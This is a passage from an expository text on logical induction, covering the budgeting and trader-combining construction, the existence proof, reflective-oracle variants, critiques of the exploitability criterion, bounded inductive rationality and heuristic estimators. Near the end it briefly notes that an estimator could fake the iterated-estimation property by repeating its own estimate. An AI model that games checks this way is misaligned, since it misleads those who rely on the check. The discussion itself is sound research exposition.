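| World | Money left | Possible loss today | Fraction it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cents | 80 cents | ½ |
| B | $2 | $1 | all |
| C | 90 cents | $1.20 | ¾ |

World A sets the limit, so Budgeter halves the order. Budgeter compares losses with money separately in each world. A cruder rule that compared the largest loss in the table with the smallest amount of money would have cut the order to a third, which is smaller than necessary.

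Budgeter also stops trading permanently once the original trader would have ended a day with losses of at least *b* dollars in some world plausible on that day. In the example, the original order would have left the trader 40 cents over budget in world A, so the half order is Budgeter's last, even if a proof later rules out world A.

When a trader can't afford a trade, Budgeter shrinks the order, which keeps the formula continuous. Refusing the trade would make the formula jump, because the size of the loss depends on today's prices. The money left depends only on earlier prices, which the program already has, so it enters the formula as an ordinary number. The rest of the formula uses only the permitted operations.

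A trader's budget can determine whether it exploits a market. The trader that buys "1+1=2" every day at 50 cents is at most $4.50 down if the proof arrives on day 10. With a budget of $4, it spends everything by day 8 and stops with eight shares. After the proof it is $4 ahead and stays there, so it doesn't exploit the market. With a budget of $5, it never runs out, and Budgeter leaves all its orders unchanged. In general, if a trader exploits a market, so does a copy of it with a large enough budget, because the definition of exploitation requires the trader's losses to have a limit.

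### Combining all the traders

The next part of the program, called TradingFirm, needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders. No program can tell in every case whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard method of listing every pair of a program and a polynomial, such as *n*³ + 5. On day *n*, TradingFirm runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid trading strategy by then, TradingFirm uses that strategy. Otherwise, it uses an empty order. The list therefore contains only efficiently computable traders, and it contains all of them because some polynomial allows each one's program enough time.

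TradingFirm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader number *k* with budget *b* by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds them all together. The first trader with a $1 budget has a weight of ¼, and the third trader with a $5 budget has a weight of 1/256. The weights keep the total loss small. A copy can lose at most *b* dollars, so all the copies of trader *k* together can lose at most

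2⁻ᵏ × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2⁻ᵏ × 2

dollars. Adding this up over all the traders gives $2.

There are infinitely many copies, but TradingFirm must write a finite formula each day. Trader *k* therefore starts on day *k*, which leaves only *n* traders on day *n*. Missing the earlier days changes a trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, so it doesn't affect whether the trader exploits the market. There are also infinitely many budgets, but TradingFirm can compute a limit on the size of all the orders so far without using today's prices. Budgets above this limit have no effect, so a trader's copies with those budgets all place the same order. TradingFirm writes that order once and adds up the copies' weights.

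Now suppose that some efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It appears on the list as trader *k*, and its copy with some budget *b* exploits the market too. If that copy's net worth in some plausible world is V, TradingFirm's net worth there is at least

2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇV − 2,

because all the other copies together can't lose more than $2. V has no upper limit, so TradingFirm's net worth has none either. Its losses never exceed $2, so TradingFirm exploits the market.

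### The existence proof

Each day, the complete program runs TradingFirm and then MarketMaker. On day *n*, TradingFirm uses the prices from earlier days and the theorems listed so far to write one combined formula. MarketMaker then sets the day's prices so that this formula gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

TradingFirm can't exploit the resulting market, because MarketMaker limits its total gain to $1. If any efficiently computable trader exploited the market, TradingFirm would too. So no efficiently computable trader can exploit it, and the market is a logical inductor. The proof makes no assumptions about the deductive process beyond its definition, so every deductive process has a logical inductor.

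TradingFirm takes far too long to count as efficiently computable, since it has to be slower than every trader in the class it represents. This is not a problem, because MarketMaker can use any single trader's formulas to find prices that the trader cannot exploit, however slow that trader is.

The two limits also bound how much a particular trader can make. TradingFirm's net worth never exceeds $1, so V is never more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. This is $768 for the third trader with a $5 budget and about 4 × 10³³ dollars for the hundredth trader with a $10 budget. Simple traders that come early on the list therefore have much more influence than later ones.

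Theorems affect the prices only through the traders. Some traders' programs read the theorems and respond to them, and Budgeter uses them to determine which worlds are plausible. Suppose traders disagree about φ and the deductive process then lists φ. The worlds in which φ is false no longer limit the buyers' orders. Anyone who keeps selling φ for less than $1 loses money on every share in every plausible world, and eventually has to stop. The traders who were wrong lose their influence on the price, much as with the Kelly bettors.

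### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues call the program theoretically interesting but impractical. They chose definitions that make the proofs clear but the program slow. They don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders and MarketMaker tries the prices, but it is certainly enormous. If a formula mentioned only 20 sentences and MarketMaker tried only whole numbers of cents, there would be about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists, and checking each one could involve up to a million worlds.

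"Logical Induction" predicts a trade-off between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to settle, but leaves open the size of the trade-off. It also proves a limit that applies to every logical inductor. The price of each provable sentence approaches $1, but no program can calculate, for every sentence and every margin (such as one cent), a day after which the price is sure to stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable.

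If such a program existed, someone could find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program names, on which the price differs from $1 by more than the margin. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, a logical inductor's price for it settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would therefore always give the answer, but no program can decide in general whether a sentence of arithmetic is provable.

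### From safe prices back to traders

The proof uses the traders to construct prices that they cannot exploit. The prices of any logical inductor, even one that works in a completely different way, can also be described as those of a market in which all the efficiently computable traders take part.

These traders, each with a budget and a weight, place a combined order T. Another trader, M, takes the opposite side of every trade. If T is an order to buy three shares of φ, M sells three. The market's prices are therefore clearing prices, at which buyers want exactly as many shares as sellers offer.

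Without budgets, this would work for any prices, even absurd ones, and so would prove nothing. Budgets matter because M loses whatever T gains, so M would need unlimited money to keep trading if T exploited the prices. If T's gains have a limit, any budget larger than that limit is enough.

With infinitely many traders, limited gains can add up to an unlimited total, so the weights must be small enough to prevent this. In a logical inductor, each budgeted trader's gain has some limit, which may differ from trader to trader. If the first trader's weight keeps its gain below 50 cents, the second's keeps its gain below 25 cents, and so on, then T gains less than $1 in total, and a $1 budget is enough for M. There may be no way to compute these weights, but the result requires only that they exist.

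This result shows that a logical inductor's prices are consistent with a market of this kind. It doesn't show that the traders' demand determines those prices, since a trader M that takes the opposite side of T's trades at every price would make every price a clearing price.

### Replacing the search with an oracle

Another version of the market gets its prices from a reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

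The random answers prevent a paradox like the one about the sentence's own price. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The proof that such oracles exist uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's.

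In the oracle version, a trader's program can query the market's current probabilities directly, so the trader no longer needs to write a formula for the reasoner to evaluate. The oracle has to limit the running time of the programs it answers questions about, and no trader that stays within a chosen time limit can exploit the market.

The bets also take a different form, in which the trader and the market each spread $1 over the possible worlds every day. If *x* is the true world, and the trader put T(*x*) dollars on it and the market put P(*x*), the trader receives T(*x*)/P(*x*) dollars for its $1. Suppose the market gives φ a probability of ½. A trader that believes φ can spread its dollar over only the worlds in which φ is true, in the same proportions as the market. It then has twice as much as the market on each of those worlds, so it receives $2 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.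 Spending $1 on shares of φ at 50 cents each would pay the same.

The market's distribution is a mixture of the traders' distributions, plus a small share spread evenly over all the worlds. To draw a world from it, the market chooses a program and a budget at random, with budget *b* having probability 2⁻ᵇ, and samples from that trader's distribution. If the trader takes too long or might exceed its budget, the market samples from its own distribution instead, which has the same effect as the trader not trading. The market's distribution is therefore defined in terms of itself, which the oracle makes possible.

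The proof that no permitted trader exploits this market follows the same steps as the original proof, using budgets and a combined trader. Unlike the original market, this one has probabilities over whole worlds every day. But its traders can't lose more than $1 on a day's trade, and some proofs about logical inductors use traders that break this limit. It is therefore still a conjecture that the oracle version shares all of a logical inductor's good properties.

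*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the same kind of oracle to a predictor of binary sequences. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses that programs can express, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Its forecasts are computable only in the limit, so it is not one of the computable hypotheses it was meant to compete with. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so a hypothesis can use the predictor's forecasts and correct them.

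Kusum uses this to prove a version of the betting law of large numbers. If Skeptic bets against the predictor by a computable rule, his strategy corresponds to a rival hypothesis in the class. No hypothesis in the class can outperform the predictor by more than a fixed factor, so Skeptic's capital is bounded. Therefore, on every sequence, the forecasts in any range match the observed frequency in the long run, provided the predictor keeps making forecasts in that range and the test has smooth edges.

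The predictor can also learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule, but Kusum's predictor becomes almost certain of the repeated bits.

Kusum compares these results with those for logical inductors. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove one result that guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, and another that guarantees it approaches zero if enough feedback arrives. Kusum's result holds without a separate condition on feedback, because the predictor sees each bit before it forecasts the next. A reasoner that bets on mathematics may wait much longer for a proof, or may never get one.

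## What resistance to exploitation does and does not show

The existence proof shows that a program can resist exploitation by every efficiently computable trader, but not that the program's beliefs are good. The case for making exploitability the central test of such beliefs has three premises.

1. If an efficient method can find a pattern that the prices ignore, some efficiently computable trader can profit from it.
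2. If a trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited loss, something is wrong with the prices.
3. If one criterion implies many properties that people wanted for separate reasons, it has captured part of what good reasoning is.

### Turning a pattern into a profit

Garrabrant and colleagues support the claim that traders can profit from patterns by constructing such traders. For example, suppose the market takes daily bets on whether digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7. Suppose also that a tenth of these sentences are true, and that no efficient method can select sentences with a different proportion. If the market keeps charging 6 cents, a trader can buy shares while never holding more than one share in total of sentences that the deductive process hasn't settled.

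After buying 1,000 shares, the trader has spent $60. About 100 of those shares are in true sentences, and at most one share is still unsettled, so the holdings are worth at least about $99 in every plausible world, $39 more than the trader spent. The trader's gains have no limit, so a logical inductor's price for these sentences must approach 10 cents. The same reasoning applies to any list of theorems that a program can write out efficiently. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, even if the proofs come much later.

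This trader profits because its bets keep settling. The premise is much less secure for a pattern that proofs never confirm.

### Certainty about every case

The claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent means that no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. Anyone can check the possible proofs one at a time, and if the axioms are consistent, no check will ever find a contradiction. But Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so a world in which the claim is false always remains plausible.

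A logical inductor that learns only the theorems of Peano arithmetic can't become certain of the claim. If the claim's price approached $1, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares of it at higher and higher prices. In the same way, if the price of an unrefuted sentence approaches zero, a trader can exploit the market by buying its shares at lower and lower prices.

Many people would want a reasoner to do better. Gaifman's condition requires a reasoner's confidence in a true generalisation to approach certainty as the reasoner checks more and more cases, provided that every case is eventually checked. Mercier and colleagues explain the appeal with an endless sequence of swans. "All swans are white" seems to mean just that the first is white, the second is white, and so on, so someone who had seen them all would have nothing left to doubt.

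As with Goldbach's conjecture, this condition demands too much in arithmetic. It even requires a coherent reasoner to settle the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. If the conjecture is true, Peano arithmetic can prove each case by exhibiting a pair, so the condition makes the reasoner certain of it. If it is false, there is a last pair, and Peano arithmetic can rule out each later candidate, so the condition makes the reasoner certain that the conjecture is false.

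No program's prices can approach beliefs that get every such question right.

Sawin and Demski proved a stronger result in 2013. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it shows that no computable process can approach beliefs that satisfy Gaifman's condition, obey even a weak form of coherence, and avoid certainty about anything the axioms leave open. Logical induction meets the last two requirements but not Gaifman's condition.

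That is a good defence of the criterion, since no computable reasoner can meet this condition and keep the other virtues. The reasoner also keeps much of the condition's appeal. If the axioms are consistent, "No proof of fewer than *n* characters ends in a contradiction" is a theorem for each *n*, so the price of the *n*th such sentence approaches $1 as *n* grows. The reasoner learns to expect that the next stretch of cases will hold, but it doesn't become certain that every case holds.

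Stronger axioms, such as the usual ones for set theory, prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A reasoner that received those theorems would become certain of the claim, but it would then be uncertain in the same way about the consistency of set theory. The premise about patterns therefore needs the qualification that proofs must eventually determine the value of the trader's bets, at least for the portfolio as a whole.

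### A million absurd days

The premise is that a reasoner's beliefs are faulty if a trader can make unlimited gains from them. The usual objections to betting arguments don't defeat it, because the reasoner's prices are its beliefs by definition and the lost money is only a symptom of the fault. The trader that exploits a fixed price list is a harder case, since its gains depend on worlds that the reasoner considers less and less probable. The criterion is weakest when no trader can make unlimited gains, because the premise doesn't imply that such a market is free of faults.

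A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if someone replaces its first million price lists with lists that price every sentence at $1, including contradictions. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this by converting any trader that exploits the altered market into one that exploits the original.

The new trader's program copies the old one's formulas but replaces each reference to a price from the first million days with the number from the altered list, which is always 1. From day 1,000,001 on, both traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their accounts differ only by what they gained or lost in the first million days, which is at most some fixed amount. If the old trader's losses have a limit and its gains don't, the same is true of the new one. But no efficiently computable trader exploits the original market, so none can exploit the altered one.

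The same proof works for any prices over any finite number of days, so every finite record of prices, however absurd, is the beginning of some logical inductor's record. No one could tell from a million days of prices alone whether a reasoner meets the criterion, and a reasoner that does meet it may have terrible beliefs today.

Some leniency is unavoidable, since every computable market is open to a Dutch book every day. Garrabrant and his co-authors also use this leniency to prove that a logical inductor remains one after conditioning on a further sentence consistent with the axioms. Their proof divides by the price of that sentence, which might be close to zero on a few early days, so they change the prices on those days.

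### How many mistakes, and when

The program in the existence proof does more than the criterion requires. It limits the third trader on its list, with a $5 budget, to a net worth of $768. If a repeated market mistake earns this trader at least a cent each time in every plausible world, the market can make that mistake on at most about 77,000 days. For the hundredth trader, with a $10 budget, the limit is about 4 × 10³⁵ days.

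These limits cap the number of mistakes but don't show when they happen. The market might make its 77,000 mistakes at the start or spread them over a billion years, and nobody using its prices on a given day could tell whether the mistakes were over. A bound on the rate of convergence might guarantee, for instance, that after day 10,000 the prices for the digits of π stay within 2 cents of 10 cents. Someone could then decide how far to trust a price, or whether another day of computation was worthwhile.

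Bounds on how long prices take to converge can't cover every theorem, because no program can calculate when the price of an arbitrary theorem will settle near $1. Bounds for narrower classes of sentences are still possible in principle. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves write of "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that the theory lacks upper limits on how well a reasoner with limited computing power can do, and usable estimates of how much computation a given task needs. With both, a researcher could predict the results of some machine-learning experiments without running them.

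### One criterion, many properties

The remaining premise is about how much follows from the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed their program to have two of them, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and ten more turned out to follow.

Several of the ten differ considerably. The reasoner's prices become coherent in the limit. In the long run, it also learns what its own current prices are, and it trusts its future prices more than its present ones. It never becomes certain of a sentence without a proof. If a program can list an endless set of axioms and they are consistent, the reasoner doesn't rule out that they are all true. The price of the first *n* joined by "and" stays above some fixed positive amount, however large *n* becomes.

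Many of the properties on the list are much older than the criterion, so they were not devised to suit it, even though the same people wrote the criterion and drew up the list. At the start of the 20th century, Hilbert wanted to justify the methods of mathematics by mathematical means. Hintikka argued in 1962 that people who know something know that they know it, and Savage raised the question of remote digits of π in 1967. The criterion yields versions of all these properties, which is some evidence for it, just as it is some evidence for the laws of probability that so much follows from avoiding Dutch books.

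It is weaker evidence than the number ten suggests, however. The guarantees are about the long run, and most would still hold if the reasoner's prices were absurd for the first million days. A formal property can also be much less useful than the informal requirement it is meant to capture. Someone who wants a reasoner to be well calibrated, so that about 30% of the sentences it prices at 30 cents are true, usually wants this within a practical length of time. Garrabrant and his co-authors accept that people can disagree about how well their program meets such requirements, and claim only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning.

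Their program lacks three of the other five properties: Gaifman's condition, a practical running time, and the ability to concentrate on questions that matter for a decision. They consider it unclear whether the program has the remaining two. One is giving sensible answers about impossible suppositions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. The other is giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence, as when general relativity explained the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Levine (2026) is similarly modest in *Math for AI Safety*, presenting logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

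### From prices to choices

An engineer who has to decide by Friday whether a bridge is safe needs to know about that bridge, and better prices on the digits of π won't help. The logical induction criterion doesn't direct effort to the bridge. Savage wanted a theory that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes, which logical induction does not do.

Even making decisions with the reasoner's prices isn't straightforward. Suppose it must choose between a sure 50 cents and a box that holds $1. It can estimate the box's value from its probabilities conditional on taking the box. If influential traders have made it confident that the box would be empty, it takes the 50 cents. Because it doesn't take the box, bets conditional on taking it never test the forecast, and the traders lose nothing by being wrong. Occasionally choosing at random would expose their error, but a rational agent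 shouldn't have to choose the worse option on purpose.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies the betting test to decisions in another way. In each round, an agent chooses an option from a finite list, estimates that option's reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses take the place of traders, and each one recommends an option and promises a reward.

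The agent has to meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate forever, the agent may ignore it only if, in the rounds where the agent followed its recommendation, the rewards fell short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. The theory doesn't use the reward an option would have given if the agent had chosen it, so the problem with the box doesn't arise.

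They show that an auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*ni*²) in round *n*.

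Suppose an agent chooses in every round between a sure 50 cents and an offer that pays $1 only if the agent turns it down, so taking the offer always yields nothing. Hypothesis 1 recommends the offer and promises 80 cents, while hypothesis 2 recommends the sure 50 cents and promises 50 cents. Once hypothesis 2 can afford its bid, it gets back whatever it pays, while hypothesis 1 loses at least 50 cents every time it wins. Hypothesis 1's allowances over the first million rounds total about $14.39, so it can outbid hypothesis 2 at most 28 times.

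Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an efficient method can always find an option that pays at least some amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. For example, nobody can keep extracting money from an agent that could always take 50 cents instead. The agent also needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, far less than the logical inductor in the existence proof.

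This answers only part of Savage's request. The agent's hypotheses can be about the decision it faces, so it needn't price every sentence of arithmetic. But each round counts only for its own reward, so the agent gets no credit for a calculation that lowers its reward now and raises it later. Its guarantees are also about the long run. Oesterheld and his co-authors leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would make an agent's beliefs coherent, as the logical induction criterion does.

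### The logic inside the accounts

Coherence is perhaps the most impressive property that follows from the criterion, but the theory assumes part of it from the start. A trader's net worth depends on plausible worlds, all of which follow the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not". The accounting rules therefore make one share of φ and one share of "not φ" worth exactly $1 together.

A theorist could get the same effect with an explicit exchange rule. Suppose the reasoner must pay $1 to anyone who hands over one share of φ and one share of "not φ". If φ costs 50 cents and "not φ" costs 45, a trader can buy a fifth of a share of each for 19 cents and exchange them for 20. With this rule, the theorist has plainly decided in advance that the pair is worth $1. That decision presupposes classical logic, so the trader's profit gives people who doubt classical logic no reason to change their minds.

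Different rules would give different logics. In intuitionistic logic, "φ or not φ" isn't automatically true, because a claim counts as true only if there is a way to prove it. Researchers have discussed a version of logical induction based on this logic, in which the prices of φ and "not φ" need not add to $1. Conditioning on "φ or not φ" restores the classical probabilities.

A more radical proposal starts with goods that need not be sentences, priced between zero and $1, and derives the logic from the exchanges that can never lose money. For example, a ticket that pays if it rains is always at least as good as one that pays only if the morning is cloudy and it then rains, so anyone holding the second should accept the first in exchange. This corresponds to "cloudy and rainy" implying "rainy". A dollar corresponds to a certain truth, since no good can be worth more.

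Short-selling a good corresponds to "not". A trader that sells a share it doesn't own has to set aside $1 in case the share rises to $1, its maximum price, so the trader's position is worth $1 minus the share's price. If the market-maker agrees to every exchange that carries no risk, the set of permitted exchanges determines which logic the prices follow. This is still a sketch, and it lacks the exact definitions and existence proof that logical induction has.

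In its defence, the original theory builds in very little beyond those three words. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their program could receive its theorems with every basic sentence replaced by a code number. It would learn only that sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true, that sentence 8,517 is false, and so on. It would still develop accurate beliefs about arithmetic, or about set theory if the theorems came from there. The criterion shows how a reasoner that accepts a few rules can learn the rest of a subject from examples, though it can't justify classical logic.

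### Accuracy instead of money

Another defence of the laws of probability uses no bets and instead scores a reasoner's prices by their distance from the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the sum of the squared differences, so lower is better. For example, a reasoner who prices rain at 60 cents and no rain at 50 scores worse, whether or not it rains, than one with the nearest coherent prices, 55 and 45.

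| Prices for rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 cents | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 55 and 45 cents | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent prices are closer to the truth whatever the weather. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent prices on finitely many sentences, a single set of coherent prices has a better Brier score in every consistent world. In 1998, James Joyce used results of this kind to argue for probabilism. On his view, incoherent beliefs are at fault because they are needlessly inaccurate, whether or not anyone bets on them.

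The geometry is the same as in the Dutch book theorem. The improvement of 0.005 is the squared distance between the two price lists. It is also the sure profit, in dollars, of the trader that sells a twentieth of each share.

The argument depends on the choice of score. If the reasoner adds up the differences without squaring them, both lists score 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, and no coherent list does better in both cases. Joyce's defenders can reply that this is a bad way to keep score, because someone who is 60% confident of rain would expect to score best on that sentence by claiming to be certain of it. With squared differences, she expects to score best by reporting 60%.

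The accuracy argument has the same difficulty with mathematics as the Dutch book argument. A reasoner that prices each of the ten values of a remote digit of π at 10 cents has a Brier score of 0.9. A list of prices with $1 on the correct value and nothing on the others scores zero in every consistent world, but the reasoner can't use it without computing the digit. A fair test would have to compare the reasoner's prices only with lists that an efficient method can produce, much as logical induction limits the traders. The guarantee for markets of Kelly bettors already has this form, because it compares the market's accuracy with that of its own traders.

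One practical advantage of betting is that a trader can profit from a difference between the prices of φ and its double negation without estimating how likely φ is. A rival forecaster has to post its own prices, or borrow the reasoner's and correct them. Garrabrant and his co-authors think much of their method's success comes from letting each trader contribute one small piece of logical knowledge.

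### Errors that nobody can predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, judge a reasoner by whether it can predict its own errors. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that receives a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns its best guess at the expression's value. The arguments don't have to amount to a proof. The program doesn't look for arguments, just as a proof checker doesn't look for proofs.

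In their example, the estimator has to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, it treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. The average is 4.5, so the estimate for all 20 is 90. An argument then shows that the first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all 20 arguments, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

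Before the estimator processes the first argument, the expected change in its estimate should be zero. Depending on the digit, the new estimate will be between 85.5 and 94.5, and these possibilities average 90. Christiano and colleagues call this property iterated estimation. The estimator's current estimate should equal its estimate of the value it would give after considering more arguments. They also require that none of its other estimates help to predict its error. If the estimate tended to be too low whenever some other estimate was high, the estimator could improve it by adding a multiple of that other estimate.

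A trader could exploit the same fault, as Skeptic does in Vovk's game with changing forecasts. But a logical inductor only has to stop such traders from profiting forever, while iterated estimation has to hold for every set of arguments. An estimator that satisfied iterated estimation would give some assurance about its current guess, which the logical induction criterion can't.

However, an estimator can easily fake this property. Whenever it is asked to guess its own later estimate, it could recognise the question and repeat its current one, however bad. Christiano and his co-authors therefore also tried an outside check, which requires the estimator's errors to average zero over a range of problems and to be uncorrelated with a few simple predictors.

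They applied it to the average product of several random quantities that follow bell curves and may depend on one another. For estimators that only add up multiples of the predictors, they proved that finding one that passes is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently for large puzzles. They conjecture that the other estimators are no easier to compute. Estimators that pass approximately are easier to find under some assumptions, but whether an efficient method exists in general is still open.
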